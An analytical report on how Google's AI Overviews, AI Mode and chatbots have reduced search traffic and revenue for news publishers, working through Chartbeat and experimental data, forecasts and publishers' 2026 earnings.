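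Figures from single sites are harder to interpret because the effect of AI Overviews varies from site to site. *AI Overviews cut a French site's daily clicks from 750 to 400* (Rijo, 2026) describes five sites in France that the search consultant Glenn Gabe examined. One lost nearly half its daily clicks and another fell from about 80 to 25, but two held steady.

### Google's reply

Liz Reid, who runs Google's search business, has described clicks from pages with AI overviews as "higher-quality clicks", meaning that the people who click are more interested and stay longer. Search Engine Land's *Google says AI is boosting Search. Yes, but…* quotes Google as saying it still sends "billions of clicks to websites every day", and notes that the company published no data to support its case.

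Agarwal and Sen tested the quality claim in the June version of their paper. They recorded how often people used the back button to return to the results, how often they left a site within ten seconds without doing anything, and how long they stayed. None of these measures differed meaningfully between people with and without overviews. The extra visits when overviews were hidden seem to have been about as good as the rest. The researchers did not measure subscriptions or purchases, so overviews might still improve visits in those ways. But if a publisher keeps only about 60 of every 100 clicks, each one must be worth about 66% more for its income from those searches to stay the same.

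Google has also said that total clicks from search to websites are "relatively stable". Pixel Envy's *Google Says A.I. Search Is Just Great* points out that Google also reports that the number of searches is growing. If searches rise while clicks stay level, the average search must produce fewer clicks, which is what the experiment found. A stable total could also hide large shifts between websites, such as news publishers losing visits while shops or forums gain them.

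The company has also objected to particular studies, telling reporters that Pew's work relied on "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land. It disputes the 33% fall in search referrals that Chartbeat measured, according to Briefly's *AI Is Still Hammering News Sites, Google Search and Social Referrals Plunge*, a machine-written news summary. Caution about referral figures is reasonable because they show that fewer visits arrived from Google but not why. A site may have dropped in the rankings, or interest in its subject may have faded. These objections apply much less to the experiment, which recorded clicks directly and randomly assigned who saw an overview.

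Until Google added click data on 1 December 2026, publishers could not check its claims against data from their own sites. Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) describes reports that showed how often a site's links appeared in AI features, but not how often people clicked them. Google says that half of the sites that appear in AI features every day have a higher click-through rate there than in search overall.

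Early checks by outsiders are less favourable. Wilson-Beales, who writes a newsletter for publishers, found that Google's statement was not true of most of the sites he examined, though he does not consider them a fair sample. Their links appeared more often in AI features than before, but most of the sites had lower click-through rates. *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026) reports an even wider gap in a check of ten sites. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad*, reports that other site owners have found rates equal to or better than those of normal search, and thinks the result depends on whether the query requires a click at all.

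Publishers could be losing visits even if Google's statement is right. Suppose 100 people see a site's link in an overview and three click it, while the site's usual rate is two in 100. Google can truthfully report a better rate, but if the same 100 searches would have brought five visits without the overview, the site has lost two. The new reports don't include an estimate of the visits a site would have received without overviews.

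A site owner can roughly estimate how many clicks Google's AI features send by opting out of them, which Google now allows. Southern (2026), in *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*, describes a site that did so and calculated that AI features had supplied about a fifth of its clicks, though its ordinary listings may have gained some clicks after it opted out. When a site opts out, the AI overview no longer links to it but can still answer the question from other sources.

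### From one search to all search clicks

To estimate what overviews cost a website overall, its owner needs to know how many of its clicks are at risk as well as how many of those it loses:

share of search clicks lost = share of clicks from queries that trigger an overview × reduction on those queries

Both figures on the right are relative to a world without overviews. If a site would have received 100 clicks, 20 of them from searches that now trigger an overview, and it loses 40% of those 20, it loses eight clicks, or 8% of its total.

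The frequencies in the trends report and the experiment give very different results:

- At 10%: 0.10 × 0.398 ≈ 4%
- At 41%: 0.41 × 0.398 ≈ 16%

These sums are approximate because 10% and 41% are shares of queries, while the formula is based on shares of clicks, and the two can differ widely. People who type a newspaper's name into Google nearly always click through to its homepage, but those who ask how many ounces are in a pound may not have clicked on anything even before AI overviews. A site that gets most of its search visits from people typing its name could therefore lose very little, even if overviews appeared on half of all searches.

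For the web as a whole, the shortcut introduces little error, because affected and unaffected searches in the experiment would otherwise have produced similar numbers of clicks. According to the April version, people without overviews made 0.64 clicks per search across all searches, and control users made 0.52. That is a fall of about 19%, close to the 16% from the formula. Part of the difference is probably chance, since the group without overviews also clicked slightly more on searches that the extension left alone.

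For a single publisher, the shortcut could give a badly wrong answer. A site that covers only politics might get 8% of its search clicks from queries with overviews, and would lose about 3% of its search clicks. A site full of health advice and explainers might get 70% from such queries, and would lose about 28%. Most newspapers publish both kinds of material, so a company's losses may fall almost entirely on a few sections.

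By the same formula, overviews are probably not the only reason for the fall in referrals to news sites. To cause all of Chartbeat's 33% fall, at a loss of 39.8% per affected search, they would have had to appear on searches that supplied 83% of the sites' clicks. All measurements of how often they appear are far below that, especially for hard news. The loss per search could be larger for news sites than for the average website, but it would have to be much larger to explain the whole fall.

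The same reasoning applies to the executives' forecast of a further 43% fall. If overviews already appear on searches that account for 41% of clicks, a website keeps about 84 of every 100 visits it would have had without them. If Google put an overview on every search, the site would keep about 60, which is 28% fewer than 84. A complete switch from today's results page to AI Mode would reduce visits by about 32%, based on the experiment's less reliable figures. Google's AI answers would therefore have to deter more clicks per search than they did in early 2026 to cause a 43% fall on their own. Otherwise, the rest of the fall would have to come from lower rankings or from readers who ask a chatbot instead of using Google.

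## How far search traffic to news sites has fallen

Google Search sent news publishers roughly half as many visits in July 2026 as it did two years earlier. This estimate is based on Chartbeat figures, which show a 40% fall in the latest twelve months and imply a fall of about 20% in the twelve months before that. Traffic has fallen faster than the executives forecast, and the spread of AI Overviews probably explains only part of the decline.

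### What Chartbeat measures

Chartbeat sells software that shows editors what people are reading on their sites. Tools like this use code on each page that records when the page loads. The browser usually also sends the referrer, the address of the page the reader came from. If that was a Google results page, the page view counts as a search referral. Any further articles the reader opens from within the site count as internal page views, so one click on Google adds only one search page view.

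Some page views have no recorded source. Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026) calls them "dark social" and associates them with emails, apps and instant messages. They grew from about 7% of page views in 2024 to 10% in January 2026. If some of them came from Google results, Chartbeat's figures would overstate the fall in search traffic, though probably not by enough to account for all of it. PPC Land's *Small publishers lost 60% of search traffic as AI reshapes the web* puts Google Search at 5.8% of page views in February 2026, about half its share in January 2024. That drop of nearly six percentage points is about twice the growth in dark social.

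The trends report's figures cover 2,576 sites, with 797 in the United States, 1,031 in Europe and 748 elsewhere. The sites are Chartbeat customers, not a random sample of news sites. Chartbeat's own report covers more than 4,000 sites in 70 countries, and the July 2026 figure covers "hundreds of publishers". Small differences between the results may therefore come from differences in the sites covered.

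### Two starting points, two different falls

The Reuters Institute printed two sets of changes in Google Search traffic:

| Region | November 2024 to November 2025 | May 2023 to November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | −33% | −21% |
| United States | −38% | −22% |
| Europe | −17% | −17% |

It looks odd that the longer period has the smaller fall. But both periods end in the same month, so the difference must come from where they start. If worldwide search traffic in May 2023 was 100, it was 79 in November 2025. A fall of 33% that ends at 79 must have begun at:

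79 / 0.67 ≈ 118

Search traffic rose by about 18% between May 2023 and November 2024, then fell to 21% below its May 2023 level. In the United States, it rose by about 26% before falling. In Europe, it was at the same level in November 2024 as in May 2023.

The American rise may have peaked in November 2024 because the United States elected a president that month. If the election sent unusual numbers of people to Google for news, the 38% figure compares an exceptional month with an ordinary one. Owen (2024) gives this idea some support in *Google Discover is sending U.S. news publishers much more traffic*, quoting a Chartbeat sales director who told a conference that autumn that search traffic had been "relatively steady" since January 2023. If so, much of the 18% rise must have come in the last weeks before the election.

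If the American election in November 2024 exaggerated the fall in search traffic, the fall from December 2024 to December 2025 should be smaller. Chartbeat found that it was 34%, almost the same as the 33% fall from November to November. This is evidence against the election as the main explanation, but it isn't conclusive. The December figure covers the whole world and a wider set of sites, and there is no matching figure for the United States alone. Google also changed its rankings in December 2025, which may have lowered traffic that month and made the December fall look larger.

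Even if the election caused the entire rise, search traffic in November 2025 was a fifth lower than in May 2023. That comparison is imperfect because the months are in different seasons, and people may look for news more at some times of year.

### The record to July 2026

Abu-Fadel reports that search traffic fell 40% between July 2025 and July 2026, twice as steeply as in the previous year, which implies a fall of about 20% in the year to July 2025. The figures come from Chartbeat's 2026 Publisher Playbook, a customer guide based on two years of data. Southern (2026) adds in *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* that the decline in Google Discover traffic also became steeper.

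| Twelve months to | Fall in Google Search traffic | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | About 20% (implied) | Hundreds of publishers |
| November 2025 | 33% | 2,576 |
| December 2025 | 34% | More than 4,000 |
| July 2026 | 40% | Hundreds of publishers |

These periods overlap, so the 33% and 40% falls can't be applied one after the other. Only the two July figures cover consecutive periods. Of every 100 visits in July 2024, about 80 remained a year later and 48 a year after that, which gives the estimate that traffic has roughly halved.

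A separate estimate for the earlier year is a little lower. According to CJR's *Traffic Apocalypse* (2025), the analytics company Similarweb estimated in July 2025 that search traffic worldwide had fallen 15% in a year. That figure isn't limited to the news sites in Chartbeat's network.

### Small sites have lost the most

Chartbeat's figures show that search traffic fell 60% for small sites, 47% for medium-sized ones and 22% for large ones, but it is unclear over what period. Axios describes these as changes over two years. Chartbeat's own report labels them "YoY" (year over year), and Chartbeat's *Pageviews are down, but AI’s impact is complicated* repeats them without giving a time period. If the 60% fall took two years, it averaged about 37% a year.

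The one-year label is probably right, and a rough calculation supports it. Chartbeat counts Google Discover as part of search. Between December 2024 and December 2025, page views from Google Search fell 34% and those from Discover fell 16%. In the trends report, the ratio of Search to Discover was about 500 to 800, which gives a combined fall of about 24%. Large sites supply most of the traffic, so their own fall should be slightly smaller, which is consistent with the 22% figure. But the figures would also fit a two-year period if search traffic had hardly changed in the first year, so the calculation isn't conclusive.

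Chartbeat attributes the gap between large and small sites to brand recognition. This is plausible, since readers who search for a well-known newspaper by name usually click through to it, with or without an AI Overview. The way Chartbeat sorted the sites may also have widened the gap. The report gives no date for the sorting, but if Chartbeat used traffic at the end of the period, the small group would contain many sites that were small because they had just lost readers. For example, a site that fell from 12,000 page views a day to 8,000 would move from the medium group to the small one.

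### Search's share of page views, by region

Chartbeat also publishes a quarterly figure for the share of page views that begin with search. Rijo (2026), in *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds*, put the quarterly reports together to compare the third quarter of 2025 with the same quarter of 2026:

| Region | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
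| North America | 21% | 12% |
| Northern Europe | 19% | 13% |
| Asia Pacific | 24% | 17% |
| Central and Eastern Europe | 27% | 19% |
| Latin America | 27% | 23% |
| Southern Europe | 33% | 25% |
| Middle East | 36% | 27% |
| Central Asia | 53% | 33% |
| Southeast Asia | 43% | 35% |
| Africa | 41% | 46% |

Africa is the only region where search's share of page views rose, but this depends on which quarters are compared. Chartbeat's *Global audience insights from the second quarter of 2026* (2026) reports a rise from 41% to 48% between the first and second quarters of 2026. The share was 51% in the first quarter of 2025, so comparing the two first quarters shows a fall of ten points. African publishers still depend heavily on search, but their figures vary too much to show that they have escaped the decline.

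Search's share of a site's traffic can fall even when the number of visits from search doesn't, as Southern (2026) points out in *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers*. Suppose a site has 100 page views, 21 of them from search. If the total grows to 175 and search still brings 21, its share drops to 12%. The share also drops when readers open more articles per visit, because the extra page views add to the total but don't count as search.

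In North America, a growing total can't explain much of the change, because it would have to be 75% larger than a year earlier. Chartbeat describes total traffic in its network as steady. If that is also true of North America, the number of search page views there fell by about the same proportion as the share:

1 − (12 / 21) ≈ 43%

Since Chartbeat rounds the shares to whole numbers, the true figure could be anywhere from about 39% to 47%. If the total had grown by 10%, the fall in search page views would be about 37%. (This 43% has nothing to do with the executives' forecast, which concerns a three-year period and doesn't come from these data.)

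The wording of the quarterly reports can also mislead. For the second quarter of 2026, Chartbeat describes page views from search in Latin America as "falling 5%". Their share fell by five percentage points, from 28% to 23%, which is a relative drop of 18% in three months.

### The British study

Reeves reports a smaller fall among eight large British publishing groups, whose visits from Google's unpaid results dropped 7.1% between the first and second quarters of 2025. The AOP, a trade association, commissioned DJB Strategies to analyse six months of traffic, totalling 10.8 billion page views. The analysts left out pages with very few visits, and the rest made up about 80% of the groups' traffic.

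Its forecast that Google's page views will halve by the third quarter of 2027 assumes that the 7.1% fall repeats every quarter. After ten quarters, the remaining share would be:

0.929^10 ≈ 0.48

The same rate is a fall of about 26% a year, which is steeper than the 17% a year implied by the executives' forecast but less steep than the 33% to 40% in Chartbeat's overall figures since late 2025.

The arithmetic is correct, but some of the drop may have been seasonal. If seasonal changes accounted for three of the 7.1 points, the underlying fall would be 4.1% a quarter and Google's page views would not halve until 2029. A comparison with the second quarter of 2024 would have avoided this problem, but the data cover only six months.

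Other features of the study could make its forecast too mild. The pages the analysts removed probably include many old articles that answer one narrow question, and Google shows AI Overviews most often for questions. The data also end before AI Mode reached Britain on 28 July 2025, and they were already a year old when the AOP published the forecast in July 2026.

### Why search looked stable in August 2025

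A year earlier, Press Gazette, a British trade publication, had found no decline in Chartbeat data from 565 American and British sites, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Traffic From Google To Publishers Stable Over Years*. Search supplied 15.52% of the sites' traffic in January 2019, 20.62% at a first peak in March 2020, and 19.03% in July 2025.

The analysis counted Google Discover as search, so a publisher that lost a visit from Google's results page and gained one from Discover would show no change. This may have been happening, since Owen's article reports that Discover referrals to Chartbeat's clients grew 13% between January 2023 and the autumn of 2024.

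One number in the analysis doesn't fit this explanation well. Google without Discover apparently made up 96.2% of search traffic to the sites, which would make Discover's share too small to mask much. Yet in the trends report's data, Discover sent more visits than Google Search. The 96.2% may be Google's share of traffic from Google, Bing and other search engines, with Discover excluded from the total.

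Timing probably matters at least as much. The analysis stopped in July 2025, and Chartbeat places the worst of the decline after the middle of that year. Search's share in North America was 21%, 20% and 21% in the first three quarters of 2025, then fell to 16% in the fourth. An analyst looking at American data that summer would have found a stable share even without counting Discover traffic. The later figures do not show that the August analysis was wrong about the period it covered.

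### What caused the fall

Researchers have measured the effect of only one cause, AI Overviews, in a randomised experiment. They estimated that overviews reduce clicks by 39.8% on the searches where they appear. To cause the whole 40% fall alone, overviews would have had to go from appearing on no searches in July 2025 to nearly all of them in July 2026.

They were already common in 2025, so only their growth since then can have contributed to the latest fall. The Pew researchers found overviews on 18% of searches in March 2025, and the experiment found them on 41% in early 2026. If those figures also described news sites' search clicks, the share of visits left after the change would be:

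(1 − 0.398 × 0.41) / (1 − 0.398 × 0.18) ≈ 0.90

Overviews would then account for a fall of about 10%, and other causes would have to reduce the remaining 90 visits to 60. This estimate is rough because the two measurements come from different groups of Americans. The effect would be smaller on many news sites, since hard news triggers fewer overviews, but larger if the loss per search is greater on phones.

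AI Mode may account for some of the rest. The less reliable part of the same experiment found about 32% fewer clicks per search in AI Mode than in ordinary Google. At that rate, websites would lose about 3% of their search clicks for every 10% of searches that moved to AI Mode. Google's count of AI Mode users doesn't show what share of their searches they make there.

Chatbots can also reduce search traffic without sending anyone to a news site. UCLA Anderson Review describes research on how people's browsing changed after they started using large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They seem to have kept using search to find websites they already knew, but stopped using it to answer questions. Visits to the 500 biggest websites did not fall significantly, but visits to the smallest sites, some 4.5 million that together received a quarter of all traffic, fell 41.8%. The research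 covers all kinds of websites, not only news sites, and people who take up chatbots may be changing their habits for other reasons too. Still, the result resembles Chartbeat's data, in which small publishers lost the most.

Changes in the news explain little of the fall. If the quieter news year of 2025 had cut search traffic by 6%, the same as total page views, it would account for about 6 points of the 34-point fall in traffic from Google Search. For the year to July 2026, the news calendar should have helped publishers, because the men's football World Cup ran into that July.

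Google's ranking changes clearly hurt some sites, but clicks have also fallen where rankings were stable. Digiday reports evidence from the PPA, a trade body for British magazine publishers whose members include Condé Nast and Future. Click-through rates for many of its members' brands fell by 10% to 25% in a year even where their rankings held steady. One lifestyle publisher appeared on the first page for a query about getting rid of an insect about as often as before, but the share of people who clicked dropped sharply from 5.1%. The PPA was making a case against Google and may have chosen striking examples. Even so, its 10% to 25% range is smaller than the falls of 33% or 40% in Chartbeat's data, so lower rankings may explain some of the lost traffic.

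Clarkson-Bennett (2026), in *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing*, argues that AI is not the root of the problem. He says publishers have been losing habitual readers for some time, both those who visit directly and those who search for a publication by name. When a reader types "Daily Mail" into Google and clicks the first result, the visit counts as a search referral, so search traffic falls if fewer people do this, even when Google changes nothing. But Chartbeat found that direct traffic was roughly stable over two years, which makes a general collapse of habit hard to accept as the main cause across its network.

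Google was also keeping more people on its own pages long before it introduced AI Overviews. The Blog Herald's *Zero-click Google searches passed two-thirds in early 2026* (2026) gives figures from SparkToro, search researcher Rand Fishkin's firm. The share of Google searches that ended without a click to any website was 49% in 2019, 60.45% in 2024 and 68.01% in the first four months of 2026.

The share of searches that produced a click fell from 51% in 2019 to about 40% in 2024, or roughly 5% a year. It then fell to 32% by early 2026, or at least 10% a year. If SparkToro's figures are comparable over the whole period, the share fell about twice as fast after AI Overviews arrived. The earlier decline must have had other causes, such as the boxes in which Google shows weather forecasts and sports results.

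As a rough estimate for the year to July 2026, the growth of AI Overviews would reduce every 100 search visits by about 10%, and the older trend towards zero-click searches by another 5%, leaving about 86. Chartbeat measured 60. The gap of 26 visits is larger than those two losses combined, and no published data show how much of it comes from AI Mode, chatbots, rankings or a larger effect of AI Overviews on news sites than on other websites. AI probably caused more than half of the total fall, since three of these four possible causes involve it, but this is a judgement rather than a measurement.

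### Is the 43% forecast on course?

The publishers in Chartbeat's latest figures lost 40% of their search traffic in twelve months, close to the 43% that the executives expected over three years. At a steady rate, the expected fall would be about 17% a year.

The comparison is unfair to the executives in one respect, because part of the 40% fall had already happened when they answered. Chartbeat's year began in July 2025, about four months before the survey opened, and the first full year since the survey closed does not end until 20 December 2026. Chartbeat's customers are also not the same group as the 280 executives' companies. Some companies are probably in both groups, but nobody has published the overlap, and only Chartbeat's total gives more weight to large sites.

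We can partly correct for the timing by assuming that the 40% fall was spread evenly over the year. Search traffic would then have dropped about 26% between December 2025 and July 2026, while a steady decline of 17% a year would have produced a 10% drop over those seven months. For the forecast of a 43% fall to come true, the decline after that would have to slow to about 10% a year until the end of 2028.

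The fall was probably uneven. In North America, search's share dropped from 21% in the third quarter of 2025 to 16% in the fourth, so more than half of the year's loss came before or during the survey. The share was then 13% in the first two quarters of 2026 and 12% in the third. A decline from 13% to 12% in half a year is about 8%, close to the 9% that the executives' rate would give. The figures are rounded to whole numbers, so the match could easily be luck, but it suggests that the decline in North America may have slowed to roughly the pace the executives predicted. Other regions have not slowed in the same way. Over the same two quarters, search's share fell by about 17% in Southeast Asia and 18% in Latin America.

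The range of possible outcomes is wide. This is what would remain of 100 search visits if each measured rate continued for three years:

| Yearly fall | After one year | After two years | After three years | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% (the executives' forecast) | 83 | 69 | 57 | 43% |
| 26% (the British study) | 74 | 55 | 41 | 59% |
| 33% (Chartbeat, to November 2025) | 67 | 45 | 30 | 70% |
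| 40% (Chartbeat, to July 2026) | 60 | 36 | 22 | 78% |

The last two rows are unlikely to be good forecasts, because the searches most exposed to AI answers disappear first. Once a newspaper has lost the people who wanted a recipe or a definition, a larger share of its remaining search visitors are people who typed its name or wanted today's news, and they are harder to satisfy with a summary. The Lenfest Institute's *Everyone’s bracing for the search apocalypse. But are we all feeling fine?* (2026) concludes from a poll of newspaper executives that many have already been through the steepest part of the decline and may be too pessimistic about the rest. That could still prove wrong if Google shows overviews on more news searches or makes AI Mode the default.

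## What replaces search visits and what the loss costs

Other sources have replaced only a small part of the visits publishers have lost from Google Search. At the largest American news sites, visits from those sources have fallen almost as fast as visits from search. The cost depends on how a publisher earns money. Advertising income falls as soon as the visits stop, while the full loss of subscription income may take years to appear.

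### Where other visits come from

Newman's trends report gives the following shares for sites in the Chartbeat network. The trends come from Chartbeat and, for Facebook and X, from Press Gazette's coverage of the same data.

| Source | Share of page views | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Google Discover | 13.0% | Down 16% in the year to December 2025 |
| Google Search | 7.3% | Down 34% in the same year |
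| Facebook | 3.3% | Down 43% from May 2023 to November 2025 |
| X | 0.3% | Down 46% in the same period |
| ChatGPT | 0.02% | Up more than 200% in a year |

The five shares add up to about 24%, so they must be shares of all page views, not just those that come from other companies' services. Most of the remaining views come from readers who are already on the site or go straight to it. Chartbeat's *Audience Trends in the Age of AI* puts clicks between pages on the same site at 42% of traffic and direct visits at 15%.

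Discover is the only source in the table big enough to make up for Google Search, but it is falling too. If total page views had stayed level over the year, the sites would have lost about 3.8 of every 100 page views through the fall in Search and another 2.5 through the fall in Discover.

Publishers have been through a similar loss before, with Facebook. Axios' *Social media traffic to top news sites craters* (October 2023) reported that referrals from Facebook and X to the world's top news sites had collapsed within a year. Some of that collapse probably came before May 2023, so the 43% in the table would understate how much Facebook traffic publishers have lost since its peak.

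Page views from ChatGPT tripled (a 200% rise), from less than 0.01% of the total to 0.02%. Publishers gained roughly one page view from ChatGPT for every 300 they lost from Google Search. If ChatGPT's share tripled every year for three more years, it would still be only about 0.5%.

Chatbots supply a slightly larger share of traffic to the biggest American sites. *Traffic to 10 biggest US news websites down a third* (Tobitt, 2026) found that generative AI supplied an average of 0.4% of traffic to the 50 biggest news sites in July 2026. The share was 0.2% at the New York Times and 1.7% at Reuters, the highest of the 50.

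Visitors from chatbots may be worth more than visitors from search. Microsoft Clarity, an analytics service, studied more than 1,200 publisher and news sites and found that people arriving from chatbots were notably more likely to sign up or subscribe, according to Digiday. But publishers gain only one chatbot visit for every 300 search visits they lose, so chatbot visitors would have to be hundreds of times as likely to sign up or subscribe to make up for the loss.

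Internal page views are one of two traffic sources that Chartbeat says have grown. Their share of all page views rose from about 38% in 2024 to about 41% since November 2025, mainly because the total shrank. The network averaged 7.64 billion page views a week in 2024 and 7.19 billion in 2025, so internal page views went from roughly 2.90 billion to 2.95 billion, a difference small enough to come from rounding. Internal clicks also require a reader who has already reached the site some other way.

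BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, told investors that direct visits, internal clicks and app visits had risen from 61% to 63% of traffic in a quarter, according to Digiday's *Publishers swap traffic angst for strategy in Q3 earnings*. Like the earlier figures, this share could have risen only because other traffic fell.

"Dark social", or untraced traffic, is a better candidate for real growth. If total page views stayed at their 2025 level, the rise in dark social's share since 2024 would mean about 180 million more page views a week. Chartbeat sees this as a sign that enthusiastic readers are sharing articles in private messages, though the data don't measure how many readers do so.

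### How much of the total audience has gone

Total page views in the Chartbeat network fell by 6% between 2024 and 2025. Similarweb's estimates, charted in *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026), show a much larger fall in American traffic to top news sites, from about 68 million visits in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026, a drop of 30%.

The unit of the second figure is unclear. It could be a monthly average per site, or a daily total for a smaller group than the 50 biggest sites. It can't be a daily total for all 50, which would be about 100 million, or their combined monthly visits, because the New York Times alone had 406 million in July 2026, by Tobitt's count. The percentage is the same either way, and it is close to the 32% fall in two years that Tobitt found at the ten biggest sites.

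Part of the gap between 6% and 30% comes from the dates compared. Chartbeat compared the averages of two consecutive years. The Similarweb chart covers the 21 months from the month of a presidential election to August. Spread evenly over that period, its 30% is about 18% a year. The starting point also matters in Chartbeat's own data. *Audience Trends in the Age of AI* reports that weekly page views rose 5%, from 7 billion in the second quarter of 2024 to 7.3 billion in the last quarter of 2025. It calls this a year-over-year change, although the quarters are 18 months apart.

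The two companies also follow different sites. Chartbeat's network is worldwide, while the Similarweb chart covers only the United States, where search traffic has fallen faster than in Europe. But TechCentral.ie reports that traffic to British news sites fell 26% in a year, compared with 13% for American ones.

A site can lose many brief visitors and still have a fairly stable page view count. Suppose it has 100 visits, 30 from people who arrive from search and read one page, and 70 from people who read three. That makes 240 page views. If half the search visitors disappear, visits fall by 15% but page views fall by only about 6%.

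The 1,000 biggest websites of all kinds have held steady at around 300 billion visits a month for five years, according to Axios' *Web rot rising* (2026), so people have not simply stopped using the web.

Axios suggests that bigger publishers are finding ways to offset their search losses. Tobitt's figures for the 50 biggest American news sites do not support this. Their combined visits fell from 4.9 billion in July 2024 to 3.1 billion in July 2026, and search supplied 32% of traffic at the start and 30% at the end. These figures allow a rough split:

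| Visits to the 50 biggest US news sites | July 2024 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| From search | 1.57 billion | 0.93 billion | −41% |
| From everywhere else | 3.33 billion | 2.17 billion | −35% |
| Total | 4.9 billion | 3.1 billion | −37% |

The split uses average shares, but its 41% fall in search visits is close to the 42% that Tobitt reports directly. If the split is right, nearly two-thirds of the lost visits had come from outside search. A comparison with July 2023 avoids the extraordinary American news of July 2024, when there was an assassination attempt on Donald Trump and Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race. It shows the same pattern, with search visits down by about 25% and all others by about 21%.

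Google may still have caused some of the other losses indirectly, since a reader who first finds a site through search may later come back to it directly. But publishers that blame Google for the whole fall in their audience probably overstate its role. Individual publishers also differ widely from the average. The New York Times had slightly more visits in July 2026 than three years earlier, while visits to USA Today fell from 203.5 million in November 2024 to 89.9 million.

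### From a lost visit to lost money

Advertisers usually pay a website a price per thousand times it shows their advertisement, known as the CPM, so the site earns less when fewer readers visit. However, some readers bring in less money than others. Mike Reed, chief executive of the newspaper group USA TODAY Co. (formerly Gannett), has described search visitors as its lowest-value users by CPM, according to Rijo (2026), in *Ziff Davis loses 37% of Google traffic*.

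A visit is also a chance to ask for an email address. Someone who signs up for a newsletter may return dozens of times without going through Google, so losing one search visit can mean losing many later ones. A few of these regular readers eventually pay for a subscription.

To see how the same loss affects different businesses, suppose two sites each get a million visits a month, 300,000 of them from search, and each earn $30,000 a month. Search visits then fall by 43% overnight and do not recover, so each site loses 129,000 visits a month.

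The first site lives on advertising. Each visit loads two pages, and every 1,000 page views bring in $15.

The second site has no advertising and 3,000 subscribers who pay $10 a month. The price is realistic: USA TODAY Co. earns an average of $10.82 from each digital-only subscriber, according to 久遠 (2026), in *USAトゥデイ（旧ガネット）が1億ドルのコスト削減策と自社株買いを発表*, an article on a Japanese media business site. Every month 4% of the subscribers cancel, and 120 new ones take their place. Search supplies 30% of the new subscribers, the same as its share of visits. After the fall, the site therefore gains about 15.5 fewer subscribers each month than before. Some of those missing subscribers would have cancelled anyway, so after n months the shortfall is:

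15.5 × (1 − 0.96^n) / 0.04

| Monthly income lost | Advertising site | Subscription site |
|---|---|---|
| First month | $3,870 (12.9%) | $155 (0.5%) |
| After one year | $3,870 (12.9%) | $1,500 (5.0%) |
| After three years | $3,870 (12.9%) | $2,980 (9.9%) |
| Eventually | $3,870 (12.9%) | $3,870 (12.9%) |

On these assumptions, the subscription site eventually loses just as much, but it has years to find new subscribers elsewhere or persuade existing ones to stay. An editor who looked only at this year's subscription income could easily conclude that search didn't matter.

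The result depends heavily on what search visitors are worth. If they brought in only 10% of new subscribers, because most wanted one fact and left, the subscription site's eventual loss would be 4.3%. If a search page view earned half as much advertising money as any other, the advertising site would lose 7.6% of its income instead of 12.9%.

In Newman's survey, where executives could choose more than one revenue priority, 76% named subscriptions, 68% display advertising and 54% events. Display advertising is the most directly exposed of these to a fall in page views because it appears beside or within articles. Events depend less on page views, though publishers still need an audience to invite.

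### What publishers have reported

Three large American publishers announced results for the third quarter of 2026 in early November. Each change below is from a year earlier.

| Company | Traffic | Digital advertising | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziff Davis (CNET, IGN, PCMag) | Organic Google referrals −37% | −7.7% | −5.6% |
| People Inc. (People, Allrecipes, Investopedia) | Sessions on its main sites −26% | −8% | −5% |
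| USA TODAY Co. | Monthly unique visitors −14% | −32% (indirect sales only) | −7.4% |

Ziff Davis had already lost about 23% of its Google referrals in the previous year, so the two falls together leave it with roughly half of its 2024 referrals. Its chief executive, Vivek Shah, told analysts that "we're not planning on a search recovery". Revenue fell to $289.3 million, of which $186 million came from advertising and performance marketing, in which advertisers pay for results such as sales.

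Judging by Shah's earlier statements, the loss of traffic could explain the loss of revenue. In August 2025 he said that about 35% of revenue came from advertising on the company's own web traffic, and that about 40% of this traffic came from search, according to PPC Land. About 14% of revenue therefore depended on search. On another earnings call he put search's share of traffic at half, Digiday reports, which raises the figure to 17.5%. If income from search fell by 37% along with the referrals and nothing else changed, total revenue would fall by between 5.2% and 6.5%, a range that includes the actual fall of 5.6%.

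The match is partly luck, because other things did change. Revenue in Ziff Davis's health division fell 9.5% as MedPage Today, its news site for doctors, lost market share. The company is also cutting its headcount by 10% this year, but search may not be the only reason, because AI now writes more than 90% of its proposed code changes.

Shah also said the company's content had appeared in AI Overviews and AI Mode about 2.7 billion times, nearly ten times the number of clicks it got from Google Search. Those appearances can't all be counted as lost visits, because many of the users would never have clicked, and one answer can show several publishers' links.

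People Inc. attributed the fall in its core web sessions, from 2.17 billion to 1.61 billion, mainly to "AI-oriented search and content discovery experiences" (Rijo, 2026, *People Inc. loses 26% of core web sessions*). It is cutting 195 jobs. Yet its digital revenue rose by 2%, to $288.5 million, because Apple News, AI companies and other partners paid it about $17 million (49%) more to license its articles. Without that increase, digital revenue would have fallen by about 4%.

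Search accounts for less of USA TODAY Co.'s lost revenue than some coverage implies. PPC Land reported in its headline that the company cut $100 million in annual costs "after search hits ad sales". Those sales are of what the company calls indirect advertising, which is sold through automated exchanges and recommendation services instead of by its own sales staff. They fell 32%, to about $100 million a year, a loss of roughly $12 million in the quarter. That is less than a third of the fall in total revenue, which was about $41 million. 24/7 Wall St.'s *USA TODAY (TDAY) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes most of the decline to print and commercial business.

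Search accounts for only part of the $12 million. The company also blamed the loss of an advertising partner and a Google rule that took effect in June 2026 against "back button hijacking", a trick that stops readers from returning to the previous page. The company didn't say how much each cause contributed, so outsiders can't work out the share due to AI answers. Its net loss fell to $4.6 million from $39.2 million a year earlier, according to Editor & Publisher's *USA TODAY announces $100 million cost-cutting program as quarterly revenue falls 7.4%*.

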